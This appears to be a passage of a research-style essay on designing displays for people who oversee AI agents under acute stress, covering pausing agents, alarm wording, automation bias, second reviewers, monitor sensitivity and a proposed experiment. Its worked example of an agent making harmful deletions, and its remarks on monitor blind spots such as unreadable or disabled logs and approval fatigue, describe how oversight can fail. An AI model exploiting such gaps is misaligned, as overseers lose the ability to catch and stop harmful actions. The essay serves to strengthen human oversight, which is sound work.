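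Pausing an agent can itself do harm, for example if the agent is routing emergency calls or if stopping it would leave records half moved and unreadable. With a 15% risk of losing 50 units, a pause is worthwhile only if it does less than about 9 units of harm. If it does 1 unit of harm at the start and 2 more for each minute it lasts, the overseer has about four minutes to investigate. If it does 10 immediately, the overseer should let the agent run during the check. Where both waiting and acting could do serious harm, the company should choose a default in advance, and the display should show how long the overseer has before the default takes effect.

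### Proposals from emergency work

Researchers who study threat rigidity have made design proposals, mainly for disaster response. In *Reexamining threat rigidity*, Plotnick, Turoff and Van Den Eede (2009) suggest that principles from high-reliability organisations and crew resource management can reduce rigid responses. High-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carriers, watch for small failures and defer to whoever has the relevant expertise, while crew resource management trains flight crews to share information and speak up. Plotnick and Turoff (2014) make recommendations for emergency managers in *Mitigating maladaptive threat rigidity responses to crisis*. Both works draw on earlier research instead of testing a new system on people under threat.

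*Dynamic Emergency Response Management for Large Scale Decision Making in Extreme Events* (Turoff, White and colleagues, 2008) argues that people should use an emergency system every day, so that someone already affected by threat rigidity can attend to the emergency instead of the software. It also proposes that experts in different places vote on what to do, and that a display show where they disagree. Experts could abstain, wait for more information or change their vote at any time. A scale would show how far the result might move once the remaining experts had voted, and the system would count vote changes.

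This proposal addresses rigidity directly, because it treats changing one's mind as normal and makes it visible. But it was designed for disasters involving hundreds of people, and an overseer on a night shift has no panel of experts. Turoff and his co-authors also want the system to track every unfinished task so that tired people can hand over their role. Otherwise, people who don't trust their replacement may keep working until they are exhausted. This tracking would suit an overseer late in a shift without any changes.

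*From 911 to Hospital* bases its proposals on interviews with 25 US emergency medical workers. It recommends that AI give no prompts that need evaluation when a patient is in the greatest danger, offer optional help in less urgent cases, and make active suggestions only in calm ones. It also recommends showing trends instead of single readings, marking data quality, and announcing when a function has failed. The researchers asked the workers to imagine an AI that was always right, so the workers' suggestions are a weak guide to what they would want from one that makes mistakes.

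A display that stays silent in a crisis would also suit an overseer less well than a paramedic, who can see the patient. The overseer may learn about the deletions only from the display. A better adaptation would be to show only the alarm that needs a decision.

The same paper cites an experiment by LeBlanc and colleagues in which paramedics treated a simulated cardiac patient under high stress. They still carried out well-rehearsed checklist actions, but their overall performance, communication and memory of the case got worse. The experiment didn't involve AI, but its result is a good reason to keep emergency controls the same as everyday ones and to have the system record events instead of relying on the overseer's memory.

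### What to show first, and what can wait

Researchers do not appear to have tested any of the following recommendations in a display for overseers under acute stress. Experiments with deadlines support some of them, and the rest are inferred from studies of calm participants or other kinds of work.

| Design question | Recommendation | Support |
|---|---|---|
| What to show first | Problems the overseer doesn't already know about | Tested only under deadlines |
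| What to show with an alarm | The rate of real alarms, a reversible step and the check that would settle the matter | Inferred |
| What to leave for a second look | The full evidence, history and reasoning | Inferred |
| When to ask for the overseer's own view | Before showing the monitor's assessment, if a delay is cheap | Tested only under deadlines |
| How to mark missing evidence | State what is missing and that the risk is unknown or higher | Inferred |
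| How to signal a changed assessment | Show the old figure, the new one and the reason | Inferred |
| When to call a second person | Before an action that is hard to reverse, following a fixed rule | Inferred |

The first recommendation has the most direct evidence. In *Must AI Spell It Out?* (Das, Demberg and Feit, 2026), 114 people watched 24 changing figures for four drones and had to click on any that became critical. Each scene lasted about 17 seconds, and participants had read a briefing on some of the problems to come. For about half the participants, a voice assistant described each problem in full, in the order they arose, until time ran out. For the rest, the assistant shortened alerts about problems in the briefing, for example to "battery low" without the drone's number, and used the time saved for problems the briefing hadn't covered.

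People with the second assistant caught 85.8% of problems, compared with 78.5% for the others. For problems that arose late in a scene, the figures were 89.5% and 47.3%, because the first assistant had no time left to describe any of them. The assistants also differed in which problems they mentioned and when, so brevity alone may not explain the gain. The gain came mostly in scenes where the briefing had covered few of the problems.

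These results favour speed over detail when someone has seconds to act. However, people who got the shorter alerts did not understand the situation any more accurately afterwards, which would matter at a handover. A short alert also relies on the listener remembering the briefing, and stress may make that harder. An alarm about the deletions should therefore still name the agent and the records, and leave out only general background.

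Information that the overseer doesn't need at first glance can wait for a second look, but it must be quick to find. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) distinguishes cues that are available to an overseer from cues the overseer can notice. A log buried under six menus is available, but nobody will find it in two minutes. The second look should also open the original records rather than the monitor's summary of them. Mitchell and colleagues argue that a human in the loop is useful only if that person can "independently see into the loop".

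### Whose view comes first?

The luggage-screening experiments, which had deadlines of a few seconds, support asking people for their own view first. But while the deletions are still running, the overseer might do better to spend that time on the check.

The overseer can avoid most of this conflict by pausing the agent first. The display would at first show only the alarm, the pause button and the record counts. Once the agent has stopped, the display could prompt the overseer to judge whether the deletions look harmful, and then show the monitor's assessment. If the overseer can't pause the agent and has little time, the display should show everything at once.

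*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* describes experiments on other arrangements, including advice on request and advice that appears only when a person's first decision contradicts the AI. The second would save time whenever the overseer and the monitor agree, but it would not expose cases where both are wrong.

### Missing evidence and changed assessments

An AI that withholds a doubtful assessment can still influence people. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians to treat patients in written cases, with up to three conditions each. The researchers focused on conditions for which the AI's predictions were mostly wrong. Clinicians missed 31% of the treatments that patients needed when they worked without AI, 41% when they saw the AI's predictions, and 42% when the AI withheld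 its predictions and displayed the message "the model defers to you".

Withholding the predictions reduced unnecessary treatment from 55% to 41%, about the same rate as without AI (40%). But some clinicians may have taken a withheld prediction to mean that the condition was absent, even though they had all confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. The cases without AI always came first, so the order may explain part of the difference. The clinicians also answered a survey with no deadline or induced stress.

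The overseer's display should distinguish "checked, no flag" from "not checked". Of the 9,415 actions that the monitor checks and doesn't flag, 10 are harmful, or about 0.1%. If the monitor can't read the log for an action, the risk stays at the overall rate of 1%, about ten times as high. The risk could be higher if an intruder has disabled the log. The display might read "Not checked: log unavailable since 02:10", with a link to another source. This wording has not been tested, so it may not stop overseers from mistaking "not checked" for "no flag".

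A changed assessment is also easy to miss. If the monitor's estimate rises from 15% to 76% and only the number on the screen changes, an overseer who looked a minute ago may still be acting on the old estimate. The Navy's display dealt with a similar problem by plotting an aircraft's altitude over its approach. The overseer's display could show "15% → 76% at 02:14: distinct customers down from 40,000 to 39,400" and keep the message on the screen until the overseer acknowledges it.

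Announcing every small change would create more interruptions, so it would be sensible to signal a change only when the figure crosses a threshold for action, here 2% or 29%. The display should also show whether the change rests on a single reading, because some people under threat abandon a good choice after one bad result.

### When to call a second person

A second person adds less protection than expected if each checks less because the other is there. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* reviews two aviation studies in which pairs detected no more autopilot failures than individuals. In simulations of a chemical plant, people working in pairs each checked fewer of the automation's decisions than people working alone. In one of these experiments, pairs checked no more in total than one person working alone.

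Suppose an overseer working alone checks 80% of flags. Two people who each kept to that rate independently would together cover 96%. If each relaxed to 55%, they would cover about 80%, no more than the one overseer working alone.

Navy students in Driskell and Salas's experiment were quicker to adopt a partner's answer when under stress. A second person should therefore look at the records and give a view before hearing the first person's. This remedy is an inference from that result.

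Calling someone for all 585 flags would be wasteful. In the example, the overseer is considering a shutdown only in the 106 cases where the number of customers has fallen. The display should prompt the call by a fixed rule instead of relying on the overseer to feel unsure, because tired people's doubts are a less reliable sign of a mistake. The overseer should pause the agent before calling, so that waiting for an answer does no harm.

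### Fewer alarms or fewer missed events?

Designers can reduce false alarms by making the monitor less sensitive, but it will then miss more harm. *Evidence of Absence* (2026), which proposes a system to warn drivers of hidden hazards, starts from the number of false alarms a person can tolerate. Setting the false-alarm rate at 1%, 2% or 5% produced 58, 107 or 262 false alarms per hour of hazard-free driving. These figures come from only about six minutes of recordings, but they show that even a 1% rate can mean about one false alarm a minute.

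Suppose a stricter setting cut the false flags an overseer sees from 495 to 99, but also cut the harmful actions caught from 90 to 60. If the overseer paused the agent at every flag, the original setting would be better despite its extra false flags. Its total loss would be 995 units, including the loss from the 10 harmful actions it missed. The total under the stricter setting would be 2,099 units, mostly from the 40 harmful actions it missed.

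Approval fatigue can reverse this. If overseers ignored more than about 28% of the original monitor's flags, real and false alike, but responded to every flag from the stricter monitor, the stricter one would cost less. To choose the right setting, a company therefore has to measure both the monitor's accuracy and the share of flags its overseers act on.

### How to test the display

An experiment would need to vary stress, the quality of the advice and the display independently. Half the participants would go through a stressful procedure and half through a harmless version. The stressful procedure could follow *Trait Anxiety Leads to “Better” Performance?*, which combined the ice-water procedure with a second stressor and confirmed the effect with cortisol, heart rate, blood pressure and participants' own ratings. The stress should continue during the task, perhaps by having observers judge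 each decision. Everyone should have the same deadline, so that the effects of time pressure aren't mistaken for those of stress.

Each participant would supervise simulated agents with one of three displays: the red label, the informative display, or the raw evidence without the monitor's assessment. The last group would show whether any benefit came from the evidence alone. After a long run of mostly correct advice, each participant would face one decisive event in which the monitor was right throughout, wrong from the start, or right until the evidence changed.

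Some people would see new evidence that an apparently harmless action was harmful, and others would see evidence that an apparently harmful action was harmless. If everyone saw the first kind, someone who always shut down the service would look flexible. A third group would see one misleading reading that should not change their decision, to identify people who update too readily.

The main measure would be how far people update after contrary evidence:

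updating = (new estimate − old estimate) ÷ (justified estimate − old estimate).

In the example, a fall in the number of customers justifies raising the estimate from 15% to 76%. Someone who raises it only to 45% scores about 0.5. A score of 1 means the change was correct, a lower score suggests rigidity, and a higher one means the person overreacted. Asking for estimates may itself make people reconsider, so the researchers should ask only half of the participants. They should also record whether each participant changes their action in time.

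*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends that tests of oversight measure detection, the quality of interventions, time, mental load and recovery. Researchers should also record which evidence overseers open and how often they miss the deadline.

The experiment would have to be large. Suppose 20% of calm people stick to an outdated assessment with either display, and stress raises this to 40% with the red label but not with the informative display. An 80% chance of detecting that difference would require about 140 people in each of the four groups, or 560 in all, and that covers only the event in which the evidence changes. Few employers could spare that many trained operators, so researchers might start with students and then run a smaller study of operators, relying on the updating score because it captures more than a yes-or-no result. If stressed people updated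 less with the informative display than with the red label, designers should reduce the informative display to the pause button and the ten-second check, then test it again.
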